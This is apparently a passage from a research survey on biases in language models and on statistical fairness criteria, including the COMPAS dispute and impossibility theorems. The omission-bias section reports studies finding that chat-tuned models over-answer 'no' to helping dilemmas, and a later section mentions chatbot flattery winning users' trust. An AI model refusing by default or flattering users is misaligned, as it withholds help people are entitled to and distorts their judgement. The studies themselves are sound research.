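Jhang's test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The model first estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate conversation, the prompt included the fact that this outcome had happened, with an instruction to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second estimate was 2 to 4 points lower on average, as if the models had slightly overcorrected.

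This result depends heavily on the instruction to ignore the outcome. When Jhang removed only that instruction, the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol rose by 48 points and those of Sonnet 5.5 by 4. The larger rise does not necessarily mean that GPT-6.1 Sol has a severe hindsight bias that the instruction switches off.

Another of Jhang's conditions suggests a less dramatic explanation, that the models interpret the question differently. In this condition, the model learned that the outcome had happened and then received the original question again, with no request to imagine an earlier point in time. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time. Sonnet 5.5 gave an average of 75%, which is far too low if the question is whether the outcome happened. GPT-6.1 Sol may tend to read such questions as being about what is now known, and Sonnet 5.5 as being about what one could have predicted. Each reading makes a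 model look rational in one condition and biased in another. People can misread questions in the same way, but an experimenter can ask them afterwards how they understood the question, and a model's account of its own answer may be less trustworthy than a person's.

Neither study shows how a current model would review a doctor's decision after a patient has died. Jhang's models predicted everyday events, and GPT-4 judged whether someone else had acted well. A hospital that wanted to use a model for such reviews could test it by changing only the outcome in each file.

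### More rational beliefs and more human-like preferences

Errors about what is true and errors about what to choose seem to change differently as models improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions that psychologists first wrote for people. Ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. The norm was Bayes' rule for beliefs and expected utility theory for preferences. Under that theory, a person should weight the value of each possible result by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.

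Newer and larger models answered more of the belief questions correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On the preference questions, their answers moved towards the typical human answer and away from expected utility. Claude 2 gave the human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

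Two longer tasks gave similar results. In the first, models saw 40 values of a quantity that changes over time and had to forecast the next ones. Each value depended partly on the one before, according to

next value = constant + ρ × current value + random change

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of today's value carries over. People tend to overestimate ρ, so they expect a high value to be followed by values that are too high. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones came close to the true ρ. In the second task, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. Here the larger models were more human-like, because their investments depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart.

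All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the pattern may not continue. Many of the sixteen questions are also famous, and textbooks print them with both the correct answer and the answer most people give. A model may have learned both, and could look rational by repeating the first or human by repeating the second without showing how it handles an unfamiliar problem. Jhang's new scenarios avoid this weakness. Current models also did well on Jhang's new base-rate problems, so the concern is now less serious for beliefs.

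There is less new evidence on preferences, and it does not clearly support the pattern. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions, such as choosing a software setting, and asked models which option would be better for the person in the story. To test for status quo bias, some versions said that one option was already in place and had been assigned at random. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated the chance that an option was better, and this information changed their estimates by less than one point. A recommendation from an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances changed them by 50 points or more, so the models did respond to details in the story.

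This does not refute Bini and colleagues, because the models were judging what was good for someone else, and the word "random" made the existing option clearly irrelevant. Earlier findings on this bias also conflict. Jhang notes that the 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* preferred change on average, while another group found a preference for the status quo with different prompts.

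### Whether caution is a mistake

Knipper and colleagues count some cautious choices as biased. In one example, a player can take 100 coins for certain, or gamble on an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they treat choosing the certain 100 as a sign of bias.

Expected utility theory does not support this. It tells people to maximise average utility, meaning how much the coins are worth to them, and 100 extra coins are usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common way to model this is to let utility be the logarithm of a person's total wealth. For someone who has 60 coins, the two options are then worth

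certain 100: ln 160 ≈ 5.08

gamble: 0.8 × ln 260 + 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.91

so this person should take the certain 100. For someone who has 1,000 coins, the figures are 7.00 and 7.04, and the gamble is better. Both people follow the theory exactly, and they even have the same attitude to money. A single cautious choice is therefore not an error by this norm unless one knows more about the person. A language model has no wealth of its own, so when it advises a user to take the certain option, whether the advice is good depends on the user's circumstances.

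Comparing two choices can reveal an error that one choice alone cannot. Bini and colleagues explain this with a problem from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first version but gamble in the second.

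In both versions, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Expected utility theory, applied to final amounts, allows a person to be cautious in both versions or to gamble in both, but not to switch unless the two options are equally good to them. Someone who switches is responding to the words "win" and "lose", or to the amount they were told they started with.

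Even this may not always be a mistake. Some people may mind losing money they have just received more than they would enjoy winning the same amount, and they are not obviously wrong to. As with the old family house, the norm is in doubt because the dispute is about what to value. A model that advises a user does not have to settle that dispute. If two descriptions of a choice leave the user with the same money, and the user has no special feelings about losses, the model should give the same advice for both. Developers can test for inconsistent advice and correct it without deciding how cautious the advice should be.

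## Where the biases come from and whether they are the same as ours

A language model can pick up a human bias from the text it learns to predict, from the examples and ratings people supply in post-training, and from people whose judgements earlier systems have influenced. Researchers can partly separate the effects of these sources by changing one stage of training and keeping the rest the same. Their results suggest that models learn most of their stereotypes in pretraining. Post-training can strengthen errors of judgement and can add errors that people rarely make.

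### Text

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 copies of language models, saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training text is public, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning language in general. The score changed little after that, even in post-training.

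The researchers then checked whether the preferences matched the training text. Their measure builds on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Suppose "nurse" appears in 1% of passages and "she" in 20%. By chance, both would appear in 0.2% of passages. If they appear together in 0.6%, that is three times the chance rate, so the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. The more the text favoured the stereotyped wording of a sentence, the more the models tended to favour it too. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards, as one would expect of a program that learns to predict words.

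Changing the training text is a stronger test than a correlation, but the results are less consistent. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate set of ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), overall scores on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance by 19.

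*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that errors of judgement are harder to correct than stereotypes by balancing the data, because such errors pervade language. A developer can add sentences about male nurses, but it is much less clear what text would balance a habit of judging an operation differently depending on whether its risk is described as the chance of survival or of death.

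### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether judgement biases come from pretraining or from the later training on example answers. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two collections of instructions and answers that developers had used to tune them. They tuned each model on each collection separately, repeating each of the four combinations with three random seeds. They scored every tuned model on 32 biases, mostly with paired prompts.

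Models tuned on the same instruction collection should have similar biases if the instructions determine them, while models with the same pretrained base should if pretraining does. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. They found that the base mattered more. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models tuned on the same instructions were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models tuned on different ones. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

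The evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining. The gap between 1.18 and 1.33 is not large, and the two base models differ in size and design as well as in training text. More importantly, the experiment compares two sets of instructions with each other, so it cannot detect a bias that both produce.

Their figures suggest that this happens. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. On one measure, both base models scored close to zero (0.00 and 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). After their original tuning, they scored 0.53 and 0.39. On another measure, tuning moved OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most of the models kept the direction of their base model. So pretraining can determine how a model responds to tuning,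 even if the bias hardly shows beforehand.

### More reluctant to act than people are

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found it in people and, more strongly, in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

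The models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version of the question asks whether you should leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. Omission bias alone would produce "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Models often answered "no" to both, so their advice depended on the wording. The gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models. This is more clearly an error than omission bias, because nobody can follow advice both to stay and to leave, whereas many people believe on reflection that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

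To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases strongly, while the version with only pretraining had neither. This comparison alone would be weak evidence, because a model that has not learned to answer questions may respond almost at random, which looks like a lack of bias. But a third version, Centaur, which researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. Tuning in general therefore does not seem to cause the biases, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

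Maier attributes the model's bias toward answering "no" to the attempt to make it behave as its developer and users think a good chatbot should. This is plausible because a cautious "no" often looks responsible on its own, and someone who rates one answer at a time cannot see that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who asked why tuned models differ from one another. Cheung and colleagues asked what chatbot tuning adds to a model, and tuning may add much the same thing to many models.

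Models can also exaggerate a human bias. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models relied on faces more than people do when judging someone's competence.

### Raters who like familiar text

People who rate answers for post-training use their own mental shortcuts. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters who are short of time may judge an answer by its superficial features. If an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they may judge it by whichever stands out.

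Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also like text that seems familiar, and that this narrows what models say. They describe a rating as

rating = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under the pretrained model) + noise

The parameter α measures how much raters favour typical text, with typicality measured by the probability a pretrained model gives the text. If raters had no such preference, α would be zero. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated it from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

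Post-training then rewards the model for high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model. When several answers are equally useful, the best solution to this problem makes each answer's new probability proportional to

(old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the pretrained model knows three jokes about coffee that raters find equally funny, and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives the new rates, so the model now tells the jokes 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

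Part of α may be good judgement, because the researchers matched the answers for correctness but not for clarity, and typical wording is often easier to follow. Variety also depends on more than raters' tastes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, although it agrees that training on preferences reduces variety.

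The narrowing may not get worse when models replace human raters, even though model judges also prefer text that they find easy to predict. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

Post-training seems to hide the less typical answers without erasing them. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the variety in the pretrained model's answers by asking models for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer.

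Yahia and colleagues found something similar for stereotypes by looking inside the models. They added random noise to the word for a group, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the model's internal values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. Values copied from the pretrained version restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as its own values did, and copying in the other direction gave the same result. This helps explain how a chatbot can reject a stereotype when someone asks about it and still apply it in a word list.

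### Labels, and people who learn from machines

A machine-learning model can exaggerate even a slight bias in the human labels it is trained on. In the main experiment of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces, each set shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad, although again only half were.

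The reason is that the labels were noisy as well as biased. Only 63% of the participants' answers were correct, so the network often could not predict from the faces which label a person would give. The best guess is then the more common label. Suppose the labels were random, with 53% of them "sad". Guessing "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 50.2% of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²), while always guessing "sad" would match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels like these, it always answered "sad". When they used the correct labels and changed just enough of them to make 53% "sad", the network's bias was only 3 points, the same as in the labels.

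New participants then worked with the network that had learned from human answers. They judged each set of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last block of trials, their first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not just copying it. Another group saw answers from people instead and did not become more biased. One reason is that participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the network's differed from theirs, but only 11% of the time when a person's did.

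The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. When participants estimated the direction of moving dots, an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one had, though the effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, while participants who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

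Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the answers of the people whom the first had influenced, so it is still a prediction that the bias would keep growing from round to round. Flattery by chatbots is one way this could happen. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but also made them trust and prefer the chatbot more. A developer who trained the next model on those preferences would reward flattery.

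### Learning from outcomes instead of decisions

A machine does not have to reproduce the bias of the people it replaces. When Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on the true average of each set of faces, it was right 96% of the time and had a bias of only 1 point. Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a true label is often a record of what happened.

The best-known example is a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what they would do if released. The researchers trained a program on what released defendants had done. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, the program was much better than judges at predicting who would fail to return to court.

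Sunstein attributes much of the difference to what he calls current offense bias. Judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they treat a high-risk defendant as low-risk if that charge is minor. He sees this as closely related to availability bias, presumably because the current charge comes to mind most easily. The program had learned how much the charge predicts. Sunstein adds in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that the strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

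Such comparisons are seriously limited because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but the judge releases only the one whose family came to court. If family support makes people more likely to return, the program will learn from the safer defendants and underestimate the risk of the others. The admissions program's records similarly don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

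Kleinberg and colleagues were able to reduce the problem because New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The lenient judges' cases therefore show what happened to many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. This does not help with defendants whom every judge would jail.

Later evidence supports this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Using methods that account for the missing outcomes, they found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most judges, therefore, seeing the defendant in person did not help enough to make up for their mistakes.

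Inconsistent decisions can make it easier to learn from outcomes. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a program trained on past hiring can remove the recruiters' bias only if their decisions were noisy enough. An inconsistent recruiter sometimes accepts the kind of applicant they usually reject, so there are records of how such people perform. Noise had the opposite effect on the network that judged faces, because that network was learning to predict the noisy answers themselves.

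Sunstein concludes that well-designed algorithms should be able to avoid many kinds of cognitive bias. The bail study supports this for systems that learn from an accurately recorded outcome. (Avoiding cognitive bias does not guarantee that a program treats different groups fairly.) Language models learn from such outcomes in only part of their training, when they are rewarded for answers that a computer can check.

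Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models' preferences became more human-like partly because of human feedback, and that more data and computing power helped the same models estimate probabilities correctly. They have not tested this explanation.

### Whether the same error has the same cause

When a model makes a human error, we can reasonably conclude that it thinks like a person only if other processes would be unlikely to produce the same pattern of errors. The argument for that conclusion is that people show the pattern because of some mental process, so a model that shows it under the same conditions probably has the same process.

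In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the people and the network had the same bias, towards "more sad", but for different reasons. Earlier research had found that people tend to read ambiguous expressions negatively when they see them only briefly, and the participants' bias shrank with practice, from 56.7% "more sad" in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones. Brief viewing was not a problem for the network, whose bias came from guessing the more common label. More time with each picture might therefore reduce the people's bias, but correcting the network's required better labels.

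Anchoring raises the same doubt. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start from the first number and adjust too little. Such explanations usually appeal to people's limited time and memory. A language model has no deadline, and it has the whole prompt available when it answers. An anchor may influence it simply because nearby numbers in ordinary text are often related, so an earlier number helps to predict a later one.

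*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. After each anchor, it calculated the probability the model assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, then averaged the percentages, weighted by those probabilities. In most cases the average was higher after the high anchor, though the size of the shift varied greatly between models. The anchor therefore changes the whole distribution of answers, including those the model would rarely give.

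This is better evidence of anchoring than a single printed answer, but it does not show the cause. The average would rise whether the model raised all its estimates or only became more likely to repeat the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities. This contribution did not always increase when the answers did, so two models with similar anchoring may differ internally. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that the models anchor by the same mechanism as humans.

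Errors that people do not make are evidence against a shared mechanism. The models' tendency to say "no" is a good example, because Cheung and colleagues gave people the same dilemmas. Models are also sensitive to labels that carry no information. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models preferred option C even when all four options were empty. This result needs a human comparison, since people who must choose between identical options may have favourites too.

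Evidence also suggests that models' biases partly resemble ours. Models that reason before they answer often make fewer errors, much as people do when they work a problem out on paper. The parallel is closer for stereotypes if Johnson is right that people, like programs, can have them without storing a general rule.

Johnson's definition of a social bias does not require a shared mechanism, so someone who only wants to know whether a hiring tool is unfair can test its decisions without identifying the mechanism behind them.

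The mechanism matters more to someone who wants to borrow a remedy from psychology or to use models in place of human participants. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did better once they learned to count patients, but a model might not. A psychologist who studied moral wording effects only in the four models Cheung and colleagues tested would have reported a strong preference for "no" that people hardly have.

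## Measuring fairness between groups

Someone who tests a hiring tool by its decisions still has to choose what to compare. For men and women, they could compare how often the tool recommends them, how often it wrongly rejects them, or how often those it recommends do well. The same tool can look fair by one comparison and unfair by another, and in most real situations no tool can pass all three.

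### Five criteria and the complaints behind them

Suppose a program predicts whether people have a disease or will commit another crime. People for whom this is true are positives, and the rest are negatives. The program flags the people it predicts to be positive, which gives four counts: true positives (TP), the positives it flags; false positives (FP), the negatives it flags; false negatives (FN), the positives it doesn't flag; and true negatives (TN), the negatives it doesn't flag. Each fairness criterion requires some quantity to be the same in every group.

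| Criterion | What must be equal | Complaint if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | It flags more of us. |
| Equal false-positive rates (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | It wrongly flags more of our negatives. |
| Equal false-negative rates (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | It misses more of our positives. |
| Equal positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | A flag is less reliable when it falls on us. |
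| Calibration within groups | Share of positives among people with score s, which must also equal s | The same score means something different for us. |

Calibration applies to risk scores, while the other four apply to yes-or-no predictions. If a calibrated program gives some men and some women a score of 0.3, 30% of those men and 30% of those women will turn out positive.

The false-positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. In the medical test from the first section, the false-positive rate was 10% and the positive predictive value was 8.33%.

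Demographic parity is the simplest criterion, and employers or universities may have legal reasons to aim for it. But Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even a program that made perfect predictions would violate it if the groups had different base rates.

These criteria mostly compare groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a person is treated worse than others from the complaint that she is not treated as she should be. If a program wrongly flags 90% of the negatives in each group, the false-positive rates are equal, but everyone wrongly flagged still has the second complaint.

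### The COMPAS dispute

These criteria became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants using a questionnaire about topics like earlier arrests, housing and drug use, but not race. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with whether defendants reoffended. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and among those who did, it had rated them low-risk about half as often. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

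Northpointe replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk had reoffended at about the same rate. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides had their facts right. The scores were approximately calibrated, and the positive predictive values were about equal at any cutoff a court might reasonably use for high risk, but the error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff.

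### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova explained this with an equation that follows from the definitions. Take a group with base rate p. The program catches a share 1 − FNR of the positives, so true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by the share of negatives, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

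FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, if each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, then the false-positive rates are 20% and 5%.

In the first group, the program flags 400 of the 500 positives. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, including 100 of the 500 negatives, which is a false-positive rate of 20%. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 positives and 40 of the 800 negatives, which is a false-positive rate of 5%.

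The program's developers could equalise the false-positive rates, but then either the PPV or the share of positives missed would differ between the groups. If they let the second group's rate rise to 20%, the program would wrongly flag 160 people there, and only half of its flags in that group would be correct, compared with 80% in the first. If they instead cut the first group's rate to 5% and kept the PPV at 0.8, the program could flag only 25 negatives and 100 positives in that group, so it would miss 400 of the 500 positives.

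In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and equal false-negative rates, the equation would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. So much of the gap that ProPublica found follows from the base rates and from Northpointe's own measure of fairness. (Reoffending here means being arrested again, and whether a court should be predicting arrests is a further question.)

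### A theorem about risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for positives, and equal average scores across groups for negatives. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

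The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives. The average score of the whole group is then px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this equal to the base rate p, because among people with any given score, the score equals the share of positives. Therefore

p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

Suppose x and y are the same in two groups whose base rates differ. The equation can then hold in both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0. In that case every positive has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

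When base rates are equal, a program can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. It can meet them by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but those scores don't distinguish between people.

The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition. Replacing a program with a judge therefore does not remove the conflict, but may make it harder to see, because judges rarely write down probabilities. Johnson concludes that no program is unbiased in this sense, and notes that researchers extend the result to human decision-makers.

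This sense of "unbiased" is demanding, because a program that fails any one of the three conditions counts as biased. On Kelly's account, a program is biased only if it departs from a genuine norm. The theorem shows that the three conditions conflict, but it does not show that fairness requires all of them.

### What the theorem leaves possible

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration by group and equal error rates are compatible. So it is not quite right to summarise these results, as people sometimes do, by saying that calibrated scores always produce unequal error rates when base rates differ.

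An example with the same base rates of 50% and 20% shows how. In the first group, 500 people score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. In the second, 320 people score 0.5, and 160 of them turn out positive. The other 680 score about 0.06, and 40 of them turn out positive. The scores are calibrated in both groups. If the court flags everyone who scores at least 0.5, it wrongly flags 20% of the negatives and misses 20% of the positives in each group. But the predictive value is 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, and the average scores of the positives also differ, as the theorem requires.

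Several criteria can also come close to being satisfied together when the base rates are not far apart. Suppose the second group's base rate is 40%, and the program flags 304 of its 400 positives and 96 of its 600 negatives:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 16% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 76% |

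None of the three measures differs by more than four percentage points. If one group has a base rate of 20%, a similar compromise leaves much larger gaps. If the program flagged 140 positives and 72 negatives in that group, the gaps would be 10 points for false negatives, 11 for false positives and 14 for predictive value.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a method comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either its predictions must be close to perfect or the groups' base rates must be close to equal. This result does not determine how large a gap is acceptable in practice. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) write that real systems cannot satisfy conflicting criteria even approximately. That claim is too strong if a gap of four points counts as approximately satisfying them.

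### People, coins and rooms

Hedden asks which of the criteria are necessary for fairness. A criterion is not necessary if a perfectly fair program can violate it. Real programs are too controversial to serve as examples, so he invents one.

Everyone receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. A program uses the labelled chance as each person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. In the table, the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, and heads counts as positive.

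| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of the positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of the negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |

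Hedden tests the program against eleven criteria from the literature. Its scores are calibrated within each room, but it violates the other ten criteria, even though the base rates are equal. The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and therefore harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness.

He does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, for example because they might reveal that a program relies on group membership. If a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, he thinks the fault may lie in how people use the prediction or in the society that produced the differences. The best response may then be to change those instead of the program.

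### Replies to the coin example

One objection is that race and gender affect how others treat a person, and so affect the features that a program uses, whereas the room a coin is in has no effect on how it lands. Hedden accepts this but answers that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness.

That answer rebuts the claim that every fair program must have equal error rates, but not the narrower claim that programs must have equal error rates when they predict human behaviour under unjust conditions. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper that similarly argues that morally distinct types of predictions call for different fairness constraints. The coin example cannot settle the narrower claim, because it contains no injustice that affects one room more than the other.

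Another reply concerns calibration, the only remaining criterion. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. If so, defenders of calibration have to explain why programs should meet a stricter standard than human recruiters.

Hedden's own argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that calibration cannot guarantee this either, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 200 people have a score of 0.3, and the following numbers turn out positive:

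| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| 30 or over | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| Total | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

At a score of 0.3, the program is calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people. But that score corresponds to a 20% chance for a younger woman and a 40% chance for an older one. Dividing people further, by where they live or what they do, could change the figures again. Deciding which group's figure to apply to an individual is what philosophers call the reference class problem.

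Calibration within every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it. If a program makes any mistakes, the people it is wrong about form a group for which its scores are not calibrated.

Hu's objection undermines the idea that calibration by race or gender makes a score mean the same thing for every individual. Hu argues that the same problem affects every attempt to derive fairness to individuals from statistics about groups, so the objection is not a reason to prefer equal error rates. Checking calibration by race can still be useful. If a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 20% risk for one race and 40% for another, a court that takes the scores at face value will make a systematic mistake, whatever other groups the defendants belong to.

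Calibration can also conflict with the popular idea that a program should not use information about which group people belong to. Hedden changes his example so that the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The program can then be calibrated within each room only if it takes the room into account. In such a case, Hedden is inclined to let the program use group membership. The same conflict can arise with real tools. Chouldechova reports initial findings that a risk tool for the US federal courts was calibrated by race but not by gender, and one way to correct that would be to let the tool take gender into account.

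### The case for comparing errors

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that when the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, this is not unfair in itself but gives important reasons to suspect unfairness. The coin example does not undermine this claim. As Hedden explains her reasoning, a program should weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way for everyone, so it would be unfair to err on the side of caution with one group and give the other the benefit of the doubt.

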